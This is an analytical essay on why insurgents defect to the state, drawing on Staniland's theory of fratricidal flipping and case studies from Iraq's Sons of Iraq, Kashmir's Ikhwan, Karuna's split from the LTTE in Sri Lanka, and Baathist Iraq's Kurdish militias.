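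The Sons of Iraq don't fit the definition of ethnic defection neatly. Political scientists count them as defectors because they fought other Sunnis on behalf of an army that the Sunni insurgency had set out to expel. But they signed their contracts with American soldiers, not the Shia-led government in Baghdad, and many of their leaders asked the Americans to keep Iraqi troops and police out of their districts. If Sunnis' main goal was to avoid living under Shia parties, these men had not abandoned it.

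### How fratricidal flipping works

The political scientist Paul Staniland used the Sunni defections to develop a general theory of what he calls fratricidal flipping, which he published as *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2012). The process starts when several insurgent factions fight the state but also compete with one another for recruits, money and leadership, and one faction begins to kill members of another. The weaker faction can't defeat its rival, and its members can't safely go home because the rival's gunmen know where they live. The state has troops and weapons, and it would welcome men who know the insurgency from inside. The threatened faction therefore goes to the state for shelter, and the state organises it into a pro-government militia.

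A faction must still be strong enough to change sides. Staniland argues, in a passage that Voller quotes, that a shattered group has nothing of value to offer a government and cannot hold off its rivals long enough to make the move. The state must also be "permeable", Staniland's word for accepting defectors and protecting them. A faction can therefore change sides only while it is desperate enough to want the state's help and still has enough men to be worth helping. The Anbar People's Council had both the motive and the men, but the Americans did not protect its leaders.

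In Staniland's account, governments can make defection easier but rarely trigger it, because an insurgent whose own side is not trying to kill him has little reason to accept the enemy's offer. The failed attempts in Anbar support him on this point, since in each of them al-Qaeda's violence had alienated the tribal leaders before they approached the Americans.

He also found that deep ideological disagreements mattered surprisingly little. A Sunni nationalist who disliked al-Qaeda's religious programme also opposed the American occupation, so his beliefs alone would have led him to fight both. The disagreements also predated the defections, so something else must explain the timing. Ideology could still have influenced which factions started fighting each other, even if it had no further effect after that.

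Staniland's theory overlaps with Kalyvas's, in which insurgent violence is one of the two main predictors of ethnic defection. Kalyvas mostly describes individuals and villagers with grudges, while Staniland describes organisations that change sides with their commanders and weapons. They also differ over timing. Kalyvas expects the victims of insurgents to turn against them when the insurgents lose control of an area, but the tribes of Anbar turned against al-Qaeda when it was still strong enough to crush them. The tribes' repeated defeats do fit Kalyvas's argument, because nobody could collaborate with the Americans for long in places the Americans did not control.

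This also helps explain why an insurgent group would attack potential allies. Killing defectors usually works, and Biddle and colleagues point out that insurgents who let one faction leave risk being destroyed if others follow. Al-Qaeda's counterattacks broke at least three of the four earlier alliances before failing against Sattar's. An analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point compares al-Qaeda in Iraq with Algeria's Armed Islamic Group, which went to war with rival Islamists in the 1990s and committed mass atrocities. The Algerian group lost, even though the government it was fighting had little legitimacy.

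### The Ikhwan in Kashmir

Staniland had built his theory on Iraq, so he tested it on two other wars, in Kashmir and in Sri Lanka, where Tamil factions had fought one another. In both, only some insurgent groups defected, and defection was more common at some times than at others. He concluded, partly from his own fieldwork, that killings among insurgents were the main trigger for defection.

India and Pakistan have both claimed Muslim-majority Kashmir since 1947, and a ceasefire line divides it between them. In 1987 many Muslims on the Indian side believed the authorities had rigged the state elections. Some activists from that campaign took up arms with Pakistani support, and by 1990 they had started a serious revolt in the Kashmir Valley. The Jammu and Kashmir Liberation Front (JKLF) wanted Kashmir to be independent, while Hizbul Mujahideen wanted it to join Pakistan. The two groups fought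 each other as well as the Indian army, and Hizbul killed many JKLF members, according to *Kashmir* in the Indian magazine Open.

Pakistan's intelligence service gave most of its support to Hizbul, which left the other groups short of weapons and exposed. Frontline's *Death of a general* (2003) describes how some of them switched to India's side. Mohammad Yusuf Parrey, a folk singer and former JKLF member, led a group called Ikhwan-ul-Muslimeen (Muslim Brotherhood). He began to cooperate with the Indian army in early 1994, and his contact in military intelligence would ask him by radio, in code, which operation was planned that night. Two other leaders started similar groups, one with police support in Srinagar, the main city, and one in the southern town of Anantnag. By the end of the year all three groups had merged under the Ikhwan name.

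The militia recruited from many insurgent organisations, but Hizbul as a whole never changed sides. It had Pakistan's support and was attacking its rivals, so it had little need for Indian protection. Lashkar-e-Taiba also kept fighting, but it consisted largely of Pakistanis and Afghans, who would not have been ethnic defectors even if they had joined the Ikhwan. The men who changed sides therefore came mainly from factions that were losing to other insurgents, as the theory predicts. Staniland, in *Kashmir since 2003* (2013), also argues that they defected because of conflict among insurgents. He adds that India used the defectors successfully in rural areas, which contributed to the collapse of the Kashmiri insurgent groups. Armed groups from Pakistan then came to dominate the insurgency.

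The JKLF is harder to explain. Hizbul had killed many of its members, and Parrey had once belonged to it, but it did not become a pro-government militia. Its leader, Yasin Malik, declared a ceasefire in 1994 and continued to campaign for independence by political means. Perhaps the JKLF was already too weak to interest India. But unless researchers measure a faction's strength beforehand, they can use the strength condition to explain away almost any faction that doesn't change sides. Malik's choice also shows that a losing faction may stop fighting without joining anyone.

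Some evidence suggests that ideology did not decide who joined the pro-government militias. *Structures of Violence* (2015), a report by Kashmiri human rights groups, lists among its witnesses Mohammad Ahsan Dar, a former commander-in-chief of Hizbul who later led a group it abbreviates as MM. This was apparently Muslim Mujahideen, which became one of the militias. Dar may not have worked with the army himself, but at least one of these militias had roots in the pro-Pakistan camp. Frontline, however, describes the Ikhwan groups as intensely hostile to Islamists. They may have been hostile from the start or become so because of Hizbul's attacks.

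### Coercion by the Indian state

Human Rights Watch's *India's Secret Army in Kashmir* (1996) describes recruitment as much less voluntary. It draws on more than sixty interviews with witnesses, officials and others in January 1996. Some of the motives it reports fit Staniland's theory. Recruits could attack their former rivals without fear of the security forces, and some wanted revenge for relatives whom militants had harmed. Others wanted the pay or the chance to commit crimes, and the Ikhwan reportedly ran an illegal timber business.

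But the security forces also held the relatives of former militants hostage until the militants agreed to work for them, as the kadyrovtsy later did in Chechnya. They told many detainees under torture that it would stop if they cooperated. Most Ikhwan members had reportedly been detained before they joined. Since mid-1992 India had also followed a "catch-and-kill" policy of executing captured militants, so a prisoner offered the chance to change sides had good reason to think he would be killed if he refused.

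This is hard to reconcile with the claim that government policy played only a secondary role. The two accounts may describe different people. Parrey and the other leaders changed sides with their groups in 1994, and according to Human Rights Watch, the systematic use of these militias began in early 1995. Rivalry with Hizbul could explain why the leaders approached the army, while many of the men who joined later were coerced through torture and hostage-taking. There is no reliable count of how many recruits came by each route. A senior police officer put Parrey's group at between 30 and 100 men, but officials at the time denied that these groups were anything more than informers.

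### Money, troops and tribes in Iraq

Staniland's explanation for Iraq is one of several. The simplest alternative is that the Americans paid the Sunnis to change sides. The pay of $300 a month probably helped to attract 100,000 men, but it can't explain why an alliance with the Americans survived in late 2006 after a similar one had failed in January, because the tribes had negotiated payment in the earlier attempts too.

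The tribes' interests explain the terms of the deals better than the timing. Tribesmen wanted to guard their own districts and keep their own income, and they resisted orders to serve elsewhere. But they had the same interests in 2004, when the Albu Nimr, a bigger tribe than Sattar's, tried and failed.

The surge is a more plausible explanation, but it does not seem to have beaten the insurgents before they changed sides. It could not have caused Sattar's agreement, which came first. The great majority of the Sons of Iraq, however, joined after April 2007, when the new brigades were arriving, and may have taken the American contracts as a way out of a fight they were losing. Biddle and colleagues tested this using a military record of 193,264 violent incidents and the dates on which the Sons of Iraq started work in 38 areas. If the surge had already beaten the insurgents, violence should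 have fallen before they enrolled. It still averaged 97 per cent of its level before the surge, and in half of the areas it was still rising.

Violence fell faster after the Sons of Iraq appeared. The average monthly decline rose from 2.5 to 5.8 percentage points, measured against each area's worst month, and the decline was steeper after enrolment in 24 of the 38 areas. Biddle and colleagues estimate that without the Sons of Iraq, the same number of American troops might have needed more than three years to achieve what took a few months. They concluded that the surge and the Awakening depended on each other, because the defectors exposed the remaining insurgents and the additional troops kept the defectors alive.

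A before-and-after comparison can mislead because violence near its peak is likely to fall anyway, and in 2007 it was falling across much of Iraq. Biddle and colleagues got similar results when they varied the number of months they compared, which makes an accident of timing less likely. A bigger weakness is that all seventy of their interviewees were coalition officers. Officers could observe when a unit enrolled and whether it fought, but they could only guess why its members had changed sides. Biddle and colleagues acknowledge that they lack systematic evidence on what the Sunnis believed.

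The same evidence qualifies Staniland's ranking of causes. Al-Qaeda's violence gave Sunnis a reason to change sides throughout 2004 and 2005, yet no alliance lasted until the Americans changed how they operated. Policy is secondary in explaining why insurgents want to defect, but it was at least as important as fratricide in explaining why 100,000 men were able to do so in 2007 and stay alive.

Fear of Shia militias is another problem for Staniland's argument. In February 2006 al-Qaeda bombed the Golden Dome Mosque, a Shia shrine in Samarra. The Mahdi Army, the militia of the Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, responded by expelling Sunnis from mixed parts of Baghdad and then advanced into purely Sunni ones. By mid-2007 it had cleared perhaps half of Karkh and Mansour, central districts where more than 1.5 million people had lived. Biddle and colleagues suggest that if Sunnis enrolled because they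 feared defeat, they feared the Mahdi Army at least as much as the Americans, who would leave one day. In Baghdad, many Sunnis may therefore have joined the Americans to protect their own sect from another. This explanation is much closer to Kaufmann's account of ethnic war than to Staniland's. It works less well for Anbar, where the Awakening began, because almost everyone there was Sunni and the immediate danger came from al-Qaeda.

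Kaufmann's theory could also explain the fall in violence without any defectors. If mixed settlement causes the killing, it should stop once the groups have separated, and by mid-2007 Baghdad was far more segregated than before. Biddle and colleagues reject this explanation. Much of the violence took place in Anbar, where there was nobody to separate, and it began to fall eight months earlier in Sunni areas than in mixed ones. In Baghdad, once the militias had cleared one neighbourhood, the fighting moved to the next. The Musings on Iraq blog post *Critique of "Testing The Surge"* (2012) objects that Biddle and colleagues' article misread the fighting in the capital as an unrelenting battle for territory and missed major causes of the decline. Even if that is right, the objection doesn't affect the evidence from Anbar.

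### The cost of arming one sect

The Sons of Iraq had success against al-Qaeda, but it remained unclear whether they were good for Iraq overall. In *Parochialism as a central challenge in counterinsurgency*, Sambanis, Schulhofer-Wohl and Shayo (2012) warned that American practice in Afghanistan could harden social divisions and so undermine the institutions a country needs after a war. Voller reports that they made the same criticism of the Sons of Iraq, a mostly Sunni force that the Americans had recruited to police Sunni areas. By this argument, the force was likely to strengthen loyalty to the sect and hostility between sects, at the expense of the state.

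Interviews by Biddle and colleagues give this some support. Many of the officers they spoke to described tension, sometimes violent, between the Sons of Iraq and government forces. But it isn't clear that a better alternative existed in 2006. The Desert Protectors had shown the problem with American attempts to send Sunni recruits wherever the army needed them, and an American commission found in 2007 that sectarianism had made the National Police unviable. Sunnis were unlikely to trust the police to protect them from al-Qaeda. Sambanis and colleagues may still be right about the long-term harm, since an arrangement that protects people from one armed group can make it harder to bring them under a common government later.

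Voller adds that the objection applies only to governments that want a united society. Citing Iraq's earlier use of Kurdish militias, he argues that many governments facing ethnic rebellion would rather divide the rebels' group. The objection does apply to the Americans, who wanted a united Iraq, at least officially.

### What happened to the defectors

The Iraqi government began taking over the Sons of Iraq from the Americans in October 2008 and was paying all of them by the following spring. It had promised to take about a fifth of the men into the army and police and to find civilian work for the rest. Wages often arrived late, the authorities arrested several commanders, and by 2010 fewer than half of the men had the promised jobs. Some reportedly returned to the insurgency. This double defection was easier in Iraq than in Chechnya because the Iraqi government had not used blood feuds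 to bind the men to its side. Al-Qaeda in Iraq survived, and in 2014 its successor, the Islamic State, captured much of Anbar.

The Ikhwan lost their protection too. They had helped India hold elections in Kashmir in 1996, and several of their leaders ran for office, but their brutality had made them so unpopular that only Parrey won a seat. The National Conference, which then governed the state, saw them as rivals, and the authorities disarmed and jailed many of them. The army remained friendlier. Human Rights Watch's *Behind the Kashmir Conflict* reports that a general laid a wreath at an Ikhwan commander's grave in October 1998 and promised the group his full support. By then, according to Frontline, the militia hardly existed as a fighting force.

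Its former members still had to fear the insurgents they had betrayed. Frontline estimated in 2003 that about 150 of them had died in fighting since mid-1998. The National's *Militants target Kashmir's secret militia* cites official statistics of more than 3,000 dead, including about 350 commanders. That total also includes men killed fighting alongside the security forces and seems to cover earlier years, but the two figures are still hard to reconcile.

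Parrey asked for the four bodyguards and two escort vehicles his rank entitled him to, and for a new bullet-proof car, but he got only two bodyguards. In 2003 two Hizbul gunmen shot him dead as he travelled in an ordinary jeep to open a cricket match. Another Ikhwan member, Ghulam Rasool Bhat, moved his relatives out of their village after changing sides. The army paid him 4,500 rupees a month, which he said was much less than he had earned as an insurgent.

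## Sri Lanka: the Karuna split and earlier Tamil defections

Sri Lanka's Tamil insurgents fought one another as well as the state, and some of the losers joined the government side, as the Ikhwan did in Kashmir. Tamils are a minority in mostly Sinhalese Sri Lanka. From the 1970s, several armed groups fought for an independent state, Tamil Eelam, in the Northern and Eastern provinces. The strongest was the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE, or Tamil Tigers), which Velupillai Prabhakaran led until his death in 2009. The LTTE claimed to be the only legitimate representative of Sri Lanka's Tamils and killed Tamils who disputed this.

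### The LTTE's rivals

Peiris (2009), in *The Liberation Tigers in Crisis*, dates the LTTE's campaign against the other Tamil groups to 1986. The main targets were the Tamil Eelam Liberation Organization (TELO), the People's Liberation Organisation of Tamil Eelam (PLOTE) and the Eelam People's Revolutionary Liberation Front (EPRLF). The attacks continued into the early 1990s, by which time none of these groups could seriously retaliate.

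The EPRLF, then the most prominent group in the east, turned to India for help. India had trained Tamil insurgents earlier in the decade, but in July 1987 it signed an accord with Sri Lanka and sent a peacekeeping force, which was soon fighting the LTTE. The EPRLF accepted the accord and worked with the Indian troops, and its leader briefly headed a new provincial council for the north and east. This is a doubtful case of ethnic defection under Kalyvas's definition. The EPRLF fought other Tamils on behalf of a foreign army, but it got a Tamil-led provincial government in return, so it could claim to be pursuing Tamil aspirations by other means. When the Indian troops left in early 1990, the LTTE attacked the Tamils who had helped them, and by 1991 it had largely destroyed the EPRLF.

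Survivors from several of these groups then worked with the Sri Lankan government, as did the Eelam People's Democratic Party, whose leader, Douglas Devananda, survived several LTTE attempts to kill him. This sequence fits Staniland's theory that insurgents defect to the state when other insurgents are killing them.

The LTTE's violence could apparently push rivals towards the government and later frighten them back to the LTTE's side. In October 2001 TELO and the EPRLF joined the Tamil National Alliance, a coalition of Tamil parties that came under LTTE control. Peiris, who is openly hostile to the alliance, attributes this to threats, which is plausible given the LTTE's earlier violence against both groups.

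### Karuna's command in the east

Vinayagamoorthy Muralitharan, who fought under the name Karuna, came from a farming family in the eastern district of Batticaloa. He joined the LTTE as a teenager in 1983 and served for a time as Prabhakaran's bodyguard. From 1987 he commanded Batticaloa and the neighbouring district of Amparai for 17 years. Nothing in his record suggested moderation. As a commander, he fought the Indians' Tamil allies, and Peiris writes that he probably helped lead the killing of about 600 policemen who had surrendered in 1990, as well as attacks on two mosques in which more than 200 Muslims died.

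The LTTE came to depend on Karuna's eastern districts for fighters after the army drove it out of the northern city of Jaffna in December 1995. Its leaders retreated to the Vanni, a forested part of the northern mainland with too few people to supply many recruits. Karuna recruited thousands of young easterners, some of them by force, and sent most of them north to fight. He also led troops there, and in April 2000 he captured the important army base at Elephant Pass.

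Prabhakaran rewarded Karuna with near autonomy. The journalist D.B.S. Jeyaraj writes in the Daily Mirror's *“Col” Karuna’s Eastern Tiger revolt against LTTE 20 years ago* that Karuna had his own brigades, an artillery unit and an officers' college. Every November, when Prabhakaran lit a flame for the LTTE's dead, Karuna lit another in the east and gave his own speech.

A ceasefire with the government in February 2002 upset this arrangement. LTTE leaders from the Vanni could now visit the east more easily, and they sent Prabhakaran unfavourable reports about how Karuna ran the region. Prabhakaran repeatedly summoned him for questioning, but Karuna did not go.

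Karuna also had grievances against the northern leadership. He said that no eastern Tamil headed any of the LTTE's 32 departments and that only two sat on its 15-member central committee. By his count, 4,543 eastern fighters had died, 2,302 of them in battles in the north. Estimates in the Daily Mirror's *Fratricidal conflict between LTTE and Karuna Eastern Tigers* suggest that the east did supply a disproportionate share of fighters. About 7,500 of the LTTE's 18,000 active fighters, or 42 per cent, came from Karuna's two districts. Since the ceasefire, these districts had supplied more than 2,000 recruits and conscripts, compared with only 500 to 600 from the rest of the north and east. Still, the leadership trusted some easterners, who made up 75 of the 200 men in Prabhakaran's bodyguard.

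Eastern Tamils' resentment of Jaffna was older than the LTTE. Before the war, Jaffna was among the most developed districts in the country and Batticaloa among the least. Many of the east's landlords, businessmen and professionals had migrated from the north, and the Jaffna elite dominated eastern Tamil politics. Peiris suggests many eastern Tamils, probably most, feared that an independent Eelam would make this dominance permanent, though he admits the evidence is thin.

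### The break in March 2004

In September 2003 Prabhakaran ordered Karuna to send 750 fighters north, and Karuna obeyed. Early in 2004 Prabhakaran demanded another 1,000. On 2 March he sent a helicopter to fetch Karuna and the LTTE commander in Trincomalee, the third eastern district. The Trincomalee commander went to the Vanni, where Prabhakaran detained him, but Karuna refused to go.

The next day Karuna told 125 to 150 senior eastern officers that they would throw off "the northern yoke". Only the eastern political chief, Kausalyan, objected openly. He argued that northern and eastern Tamils shared a fate and that disunity would end the armed struggle. Karuna tried to persuade him by making him write down how much money the east sent north, and threw him out when that failed.

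At first Karuna did not reject Prabhakaran or the Tamil cause. He wrote to Prabhakaran the same day, "We look to you as our god", and asked only to keep his men. He told the Scandinavian monitors that he would respect the ceasefire but wanted a separate one with the government. But within two weeks he had told India's The Hindu newspaper that an independent Tamil state was unattainable. He also blamed Prabhakaran for the 1991 assassination of the former Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi, and after that he could hardly expect Prabhakaran to forgive him.

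Karuna closed the LTTE's courts, police stations and tax offices in the east and sent away the northern Tamils who ran them. His men also drove out academics, students and traders who came from Jaffna. Crowds of eastern Tamils marched in his support and burned Prabhakaran in effigy in front of photographers, which put them at considerable risk if the LTTE returned. This suggests their anger was genuine, but Karuna was also enforcing shutdowns and banning hostile newspapers, so some marchers may have had little choice.

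### The attack in April

The LTTE waited until after the parliamentary election of 2 April and attacked a week later, on Good Friday. Its troops crossed the Verugal River, which separates Trincomalee from Batticaloa, and quickly defeated Karuna's men. Between 85 and 90 per cent of the attackers were from Batticaloa, according to the Daily Mirror's *Karuna loses Eastern battle but Prabhakaran loses Eelam war* (2024). Prabhakaran had chosen them because they knew the terrain, and because northerners killing easterners might have turned the whole east against him.

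Estimates of the death toll vary widely. The two factions together admitted to ten deaths, the army counted 33, and Jeyaraj writes of hundreds. In Human Rights Watch's *LTTE Split and Release of Children*, witnesses describe seeing up to 50 bodies, many of them teenagers. Nobody could establish the toll because the LTTE kept international observers out of the area, and LTTE members or villagers had reportedly burned or buried many of the dead.

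Parents did much to end the fighting. Hundreds of them went to Karuna's camps to demand their children back, and his men fired shots to frighten them. Some parents brought civilian clothes and wigs so that the girls could slip away. Near the Verugal, villagers stoned the LTTE's vehicles and asked its fighters, "Why are you killing our children?" Both commanders had taken children from these parents' villages, and the parents took neither side in the quarrel.

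Karuna gave up within days. Through mediators, he agreed to disband his force, hand over its weapons and leave Sri Lanka, and the LTTE agreed not to harm him or his followers. He sent home between 3,500 and 4,000 fighters and drove to a suburb of Colombo, the capital, with about twenty associates, some of their relatives and a member of parliament who was a family friend. Some of the girls in his last camp refused to leave because they thought he was testing their loyalty, and he had to set off grenades to scatter them.

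### From defeated rebels to government militia

The agreement soon collapsed. Before leaving, Karuna had allegedly killed the deputy head of LTTE intelligence, whom he was holding prisoner, and the LTTE declared the agreement void. The LTTE killed several of Karuna's senior officers who had gone to the Vanni with promises of safety. It also killed his brother, attacked a safe house near Colombo and hunted former fighters who had tried to stay neutral.

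Hundreds of Karuna's men then took shelter in army camps. The head of military intelligence, Kapila Hendavitharane, protected them and gradually turned them into a force against the LTTE. The defence secretary denied any contact with Karuna, although the army commander admitted it. Karuna stayed mostly in Colombo and abroad. His deputy, Sivanesathurai Chandrakanthan, known as Pillayan, led the fighters in the eastern jungle. He had hoped to reconcile with the LTTE until the killings changed his mind.

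The faction's name changed with its aims. According to *Letters From Batticaloa* (2013), a doctoral thesis on the movement, Karuna launched it six months after his defection. It first called itself the Tamil Eelam People's Liberation Tigers, then dropped "Eelam" and became the Tamil Makkal Viduthalai Pulikal (Tamil People's Liberation Tigers), or TMVP. In March 2004 Karuna had only rebelled against the LTTE, but by the time of the second name the faction's members were ethnic defectors in Kalyvas's sense, since they had given up the goal of a separate state and were fighting other Tamils alongside the army.

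This makes Sri Lanka an awkward test of Staniland's argument. LTTE killings explain very well why Karuna's followers went to the army after April, but not why Karuna broke with the LTTE in March, before it had attacked him, unless the fear of being killed also counts.

### Why Karuna broke away

Human Rights Watch considers Karuna's reasons unclear, and the main accounts of them come from interested parties. Karuna said he acted for the neglected Tamils of the east. The figures on recruits and senior posts support this complaint, and the demonstrations show that others shared it. But the inequality had lasted throughout his career, and he had sent eastern fighters north for years, so the inequality alone can't explain why he rebelled in March 2004.

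Fear of removal explains the timing better. Mapping Militants, a research project that profiles armed groups, reports that Karuna suspected the LTTE was about to dismiss him. He had reason to. Karuna later said that Prabhakaran had humiliated him in front of others at a meeting in December 2003. Orders to give up 1,750 fighters during a truce looked like preparation for a purge, and in the 1990s the LTTE had executed a former deputy leader, Mahattaya, for alleged treason. Karuna also feared the intelligence chief, Pottu Amman, whom some observers saw as his rival for second place in the organisation. The Trincomalee commander's fate suggests that Karuna was right not to board the helicopter.

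The LTTE said Karuna had stolen its money. According to a hostile account in a Tamil magazine, Prabhakaran opened an inquiry into him several weeks before the break. The April agreement offers some indirect support for the charge, because the LTTE promised not to ask for the return of any money or valuables he had taken. But the LTTE made the charge alongside many others, including torture and affairs with female officers, when it was trying to turn his fighters against him. Even if the charge was true, money may not have been a separate motive. A commander under investigation for theft would also have feared removal, and Karuna's anger at sending eastern revenue north was part of the regional complaint.

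There is less evidence that the government arranged the split. Karuna's secretary did contact the army commander on 3 March to tell him of the plan for a separate ceasefire and ask the army to stop LTTE fighters from moving between north and east. The army refused because blocking them would have broken the truce. The government did nothing to prevent the attack in April, and the new government elected that month ignored Karuna's offers of peace. This would be odd if the state had recruited him. Some people also speculated that Indian intelligence had instigated the revolt, a claim that Peiris first repeated and later dismissed as baseless.

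Peiris wrote most of his account in March 2004, with few documents and obvious sympathy for Karuna, yet he too doubts that regional grievance was enough to make Karuna act. Karuna most likely rebelled because he expected to lose his command and perhaps his life. The regional grievance gave him followers he could not have won by telling them he was in trouble with headquarters.

### An eastern identity within a Tamil one

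The LTTE had treated Tamils as a single nation with a single homeland. According to *Reconstituting pure tamil space after sovereign erasure*, Tamils had mobilised politically around divisions such as region, caste, class and religion in the 1970s and 1980s, and the LTTE then silenced, co-opted or suppressed these divisions. Karuna could therefore appeal to an existing eastern identity. He only had to persuade people to see the northern leaders as another set of outsiders exploiting the east, which they could do while still considering themselves Tamil.

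This is a problem for Kaufmann's claim that war hardens loyalties. Twenty years of fighting the Sinhalese-dominated state may well have strengthened Tamil identity, but it also increased the burden on the east, because the LTTE took most of its new recruits from there. Eastern grievances, which had once been about jobs and schooling, came to be about whose children were dying in the war.

But the LTTE did not split neatly by region. Several of Karuna's senior officers, including his deputy, Ramesh, fled to the Vanni soon after the break. Jeyaraj calls them senior Batticaloa leaders, while Peiris describes them as northerners. Jeyaraj's account is more likely, because Prabhakaran then appointed them as the "legitimate" leaders of the east. The LTTE in Trincomalee, which is also in the east, mostly stayed with Prabhakaran even after he detained its commander. Some of the officers who cheered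 Karuna on 3 March later fought against him.

Karuna's appeal to eastern identity also limited what he could do. He had justified the revolt by saying that easterners should stop dying for the north. When the LTTE sent mostly eastern troops against him, he could keep fighting only by having easterners kill one another. Jeyaraj gives this as one reason he surrendered, along with his shortage of supplies and the fact that he was losing. In the later years of fighting between the LTTE and the TMVP, most of the dead on both sides were eastern Tamils.

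### How much the split weakened the LTTE

When Karuna rebelled, about 5,700 of the eastern fighters, close to a third of the LTTE's active strength, were in Batticaloa and Amparai. Most of them went home in April and never fought for the government. The LTTE caught some and sent them to labour camps in the north. When it released child soldiers, it warned their parents that it would call the children back. Only a minority changed sides, so the split hurt the LTTE mainly by taking fighters out of the war.

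The loss of future recruits may have mattered more. Karuna's districts had provided nearly four fifths of the LTTE's new fighters since the ceasefire. The LTTE reoccupied much of the area in 2004, but now had to operate among people who had watched it kill their children, and against a militia whose members knew its methods. Human Rights Watch concludes that the LTTE lost control or influence in significant parts of the east. It adds that the group's apparent weakness may have encouraged the army to think it could win.

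The army began a major offensive in the east in July 2006. It took the town of Sampur in September and cleared the rest of the region by July 2007. The TMVP helped, according to several sources, but none shows how many of these gains depended on it. The army's artillery and aircraft would have given it an advantage anyway. The split probably helped the government take the east faster and more easily, since the LTTE had far fewer men to defend it with.

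The split is less closely connected to the LTTE's final defeat in the north in May 2009. Without Karuna's men, the LTTE still had roughly 12,000 active fighters, and in August 2006 it attacked the Jaffna peninsula and briefly cut it off from the rest of the country. The government also greatly enlarged its army in these years, and its navy sank ships carrying weapons to the LTTE. Jeyaraj argues that the split ultimately led to the LTTE's downfall, but the numbers support the more modest claim that the LTTE entered its last war short of men and with little prospect of replacing them.

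### The militia's abuses

Karuna had won favour in the east in 2004 by letting about 2,000 child soldiers go home. As an LTTE commander he had been notorious for recruiting and sometimes abducting children, and his new force went back to the practice. Human Rights Watch warned in early 2007 that renewed fighting could lead both the LTTE and the Karuna group to take more children.

The militia also killed political opponents. In February 2005 its gunmen shot Kausalyan, the officer who had defied Karuna, along with a former member of parliament and three others. That December, gunmen killed Joseph Pararajasingham, a member of parliament, at Christmas Eve mass in Batticaloa. In 2004 he had been the only local Tamil National Alliance candidate to reject Karuna's demand for a break with the Vanni. Human Rights Watch reports that people attributed the murder to members of pro-government Tamil groups.

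Like the LTTE before it, the TMVP taxed eastern Tamils and took their children, and its abductions and extortion continued after the war. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *The Tamil Makkal Viduthalai Pulikal (TMVP) and Karuna factions* (2012) collects reports that the authorities let TMVP members arrest and interrogate people in the Eastern Province, and that the group's two factions helped the security forces run irregular detention sites. Many of the detailed allegations come from TamilNet, a news site sympathetic to the LTTE, but Amnesty International, the US State Department and a Danish government mission reported similar abuses. Some members apparently extorted money from traders because the party could not pay salaries.

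### Office, sanctions and murder charges

Pillayan soon displaced Karuna as head of the TMVP, with help from intelligence officers who found him easier to work with. In 2008 the party contested the Eastern Province's elections in alliance with the government, and Pillayan became chief minister. Karuna entered parliament that October, and the two men's followers began to kill one another. In March 2009 Karuna joined the president's party, bringing 1,750 to 3,000 supporters depending on the source, and became minister of national integration. Two months later the government took him to a lagoon in the north to identify Prabhakaran's body.

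In June 2009, 640 members of the two factions applied to join the army, which had accepted 180 by the end of the month. This gave at least some ordinary fighters the regular employment that many of the Sons of Iraq were promised but never got.

Their leaders kept their political careers for years, but the protection did not last. In March 2025 Britain imposed asset freezes and travel bans on Karuna and three former Sri Lankan military commanders for serious human rights abuses during the war. Sri Lankan detectives had questioned him in December 2024 about the 2006 disappearance of Subramaniam Raveendranath, vice-chancellor of the Eastern University. Jaffna Monitor's *Karuna Amman Questioned for More Than Four Hours in Abduction Inquiry* (2026) reports that they questioned him again on 5 October 2026 about an abduction, but does not specify which one.

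Pillayan is in much greater legal danger. Police arrested him in April 2025, and investigators have told a court that Raveendranath's captors took him from Colombo to a secret camp that Pillayan allegedly ran, where they tortured and killed him and burned his body. In June 2026 police also named Pillayan as a suspect in five killings from 2008, according to Tamil Guardian's *Pillayan named as suspect in five 2008 Eastern Province killings*. Tamil Guardian's *Pillayan remanded until 13 July, dismisses allegations as 'false'* (2026) reports that he told reporters all the allegations were false. In August the attorney general indicted him and three others for Raveendranath's abduction and murder, according to News 1st's *Pillayan Indicted Over Ex-Vice Chancellor Murder* (2026). By late November the public security minister had told parliament that police had arrested ten suspects, including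 Pillayan, over ten murders committed between 2006 and 2010, according to Lanka Newspapers' *Pillayan Linked to Ten Murders Including University Vice Chancellor's Killing, Parliament Told* (2026). Pillayan's men were fighting on the government's side for most of that period.

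## Iraq's and Turkey's Kurds: militias built by the state to produce defection

In Sri Lanka, military intelligence built a militia from men who had already broken with the LTTE. Other governments have armed part of the rebels' ethnic group, hoping that more of the group would then turn against the rebels. Most research on ethnic defection concerns its supply, or why people change sides. Voller studied the demand for it, or why governments want defectors. He argued that governments often use militias to cause defection, as well as to organise people who have already defected.

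His argument depends on militias being public. When neighbours see a man in the militia's uniform, they learn that some of their own people work with the state, which makes it harder for the rebels to call this treason. The government can also point to the militia to persuade its own supporters that the war is just and winnable. And the rebels are likely to attack the militiamen's villages, whose residents then need the government's protection whether or not they liked it before. A militia can therefore widen a split in an ethnic group even if it wins no battles.

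Voller examined Iraq's war against Kurdish rebels under the Baath Party, from 1968 to 1991, and Sudan's first civil war, from 1955 to 1972. Both governments knew that their militias fought badly but kept them anyway, which is odd if the militias were only for fighting. He doubts that this was inertia, because both governments disbanded militias when they chose to. He also doubts that the militias were meant to bribe tribal leaders, since a government can do that more safely by ignoring their smuggling.

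He could read what officials told one another because both governments lost control of their files. Coalition and Kurdish forces captured the Iraqi files after the regime's defeats in 1991 and 2003. Southern rebels saved the Sudanese files when the army left most of its southern bases after the 1972 peace agreement.

### Baghdad's Kurdish battalions

The Kurdish revolt in northern Iraq began in 1961. Its main organisations were the Kurdistan Democratic Party (KDP), led by Mulla Mustafa Barzani, and later the Patriotic Union of Kurdistan (PUK), which split from the KDP. Iraq's government hired some Kurdish tribesmen through their chiefs to fight the rebels, and called them *fursan* (knights). The *fursan* never numbered more than a few thousand. The Arab nationalist Baath Party took power in 1968 and turned them into a more regular force with uniforms, identity cards and government weapons.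 This force, later called the National Defence Battalions, grew to tens of thousands.

Instructions from 1986 set a battalion at about 500 men, all from the tribe of their commander, the *mustashar* (adviser). Security officials in Erbil wanted the men to be more loyal to him than to military law. This was strange for a centralised dictatorship that was trying to reduce tribal influence elsewhere in the state, but it suited a policy of dividing the Kurds. Local intelligence offices kept careful records of tribal feuds. One officer who wanted a new squad in the Khalifan district argued that, even if its men fought badly, it would at least set their tribe against another that fought alongside the rebels. In 1987 the authorities made one chief's appointment depend on whether he could make contact with rebels over whom he had tribal influence, evidently hoping that he would bring in more defectors.

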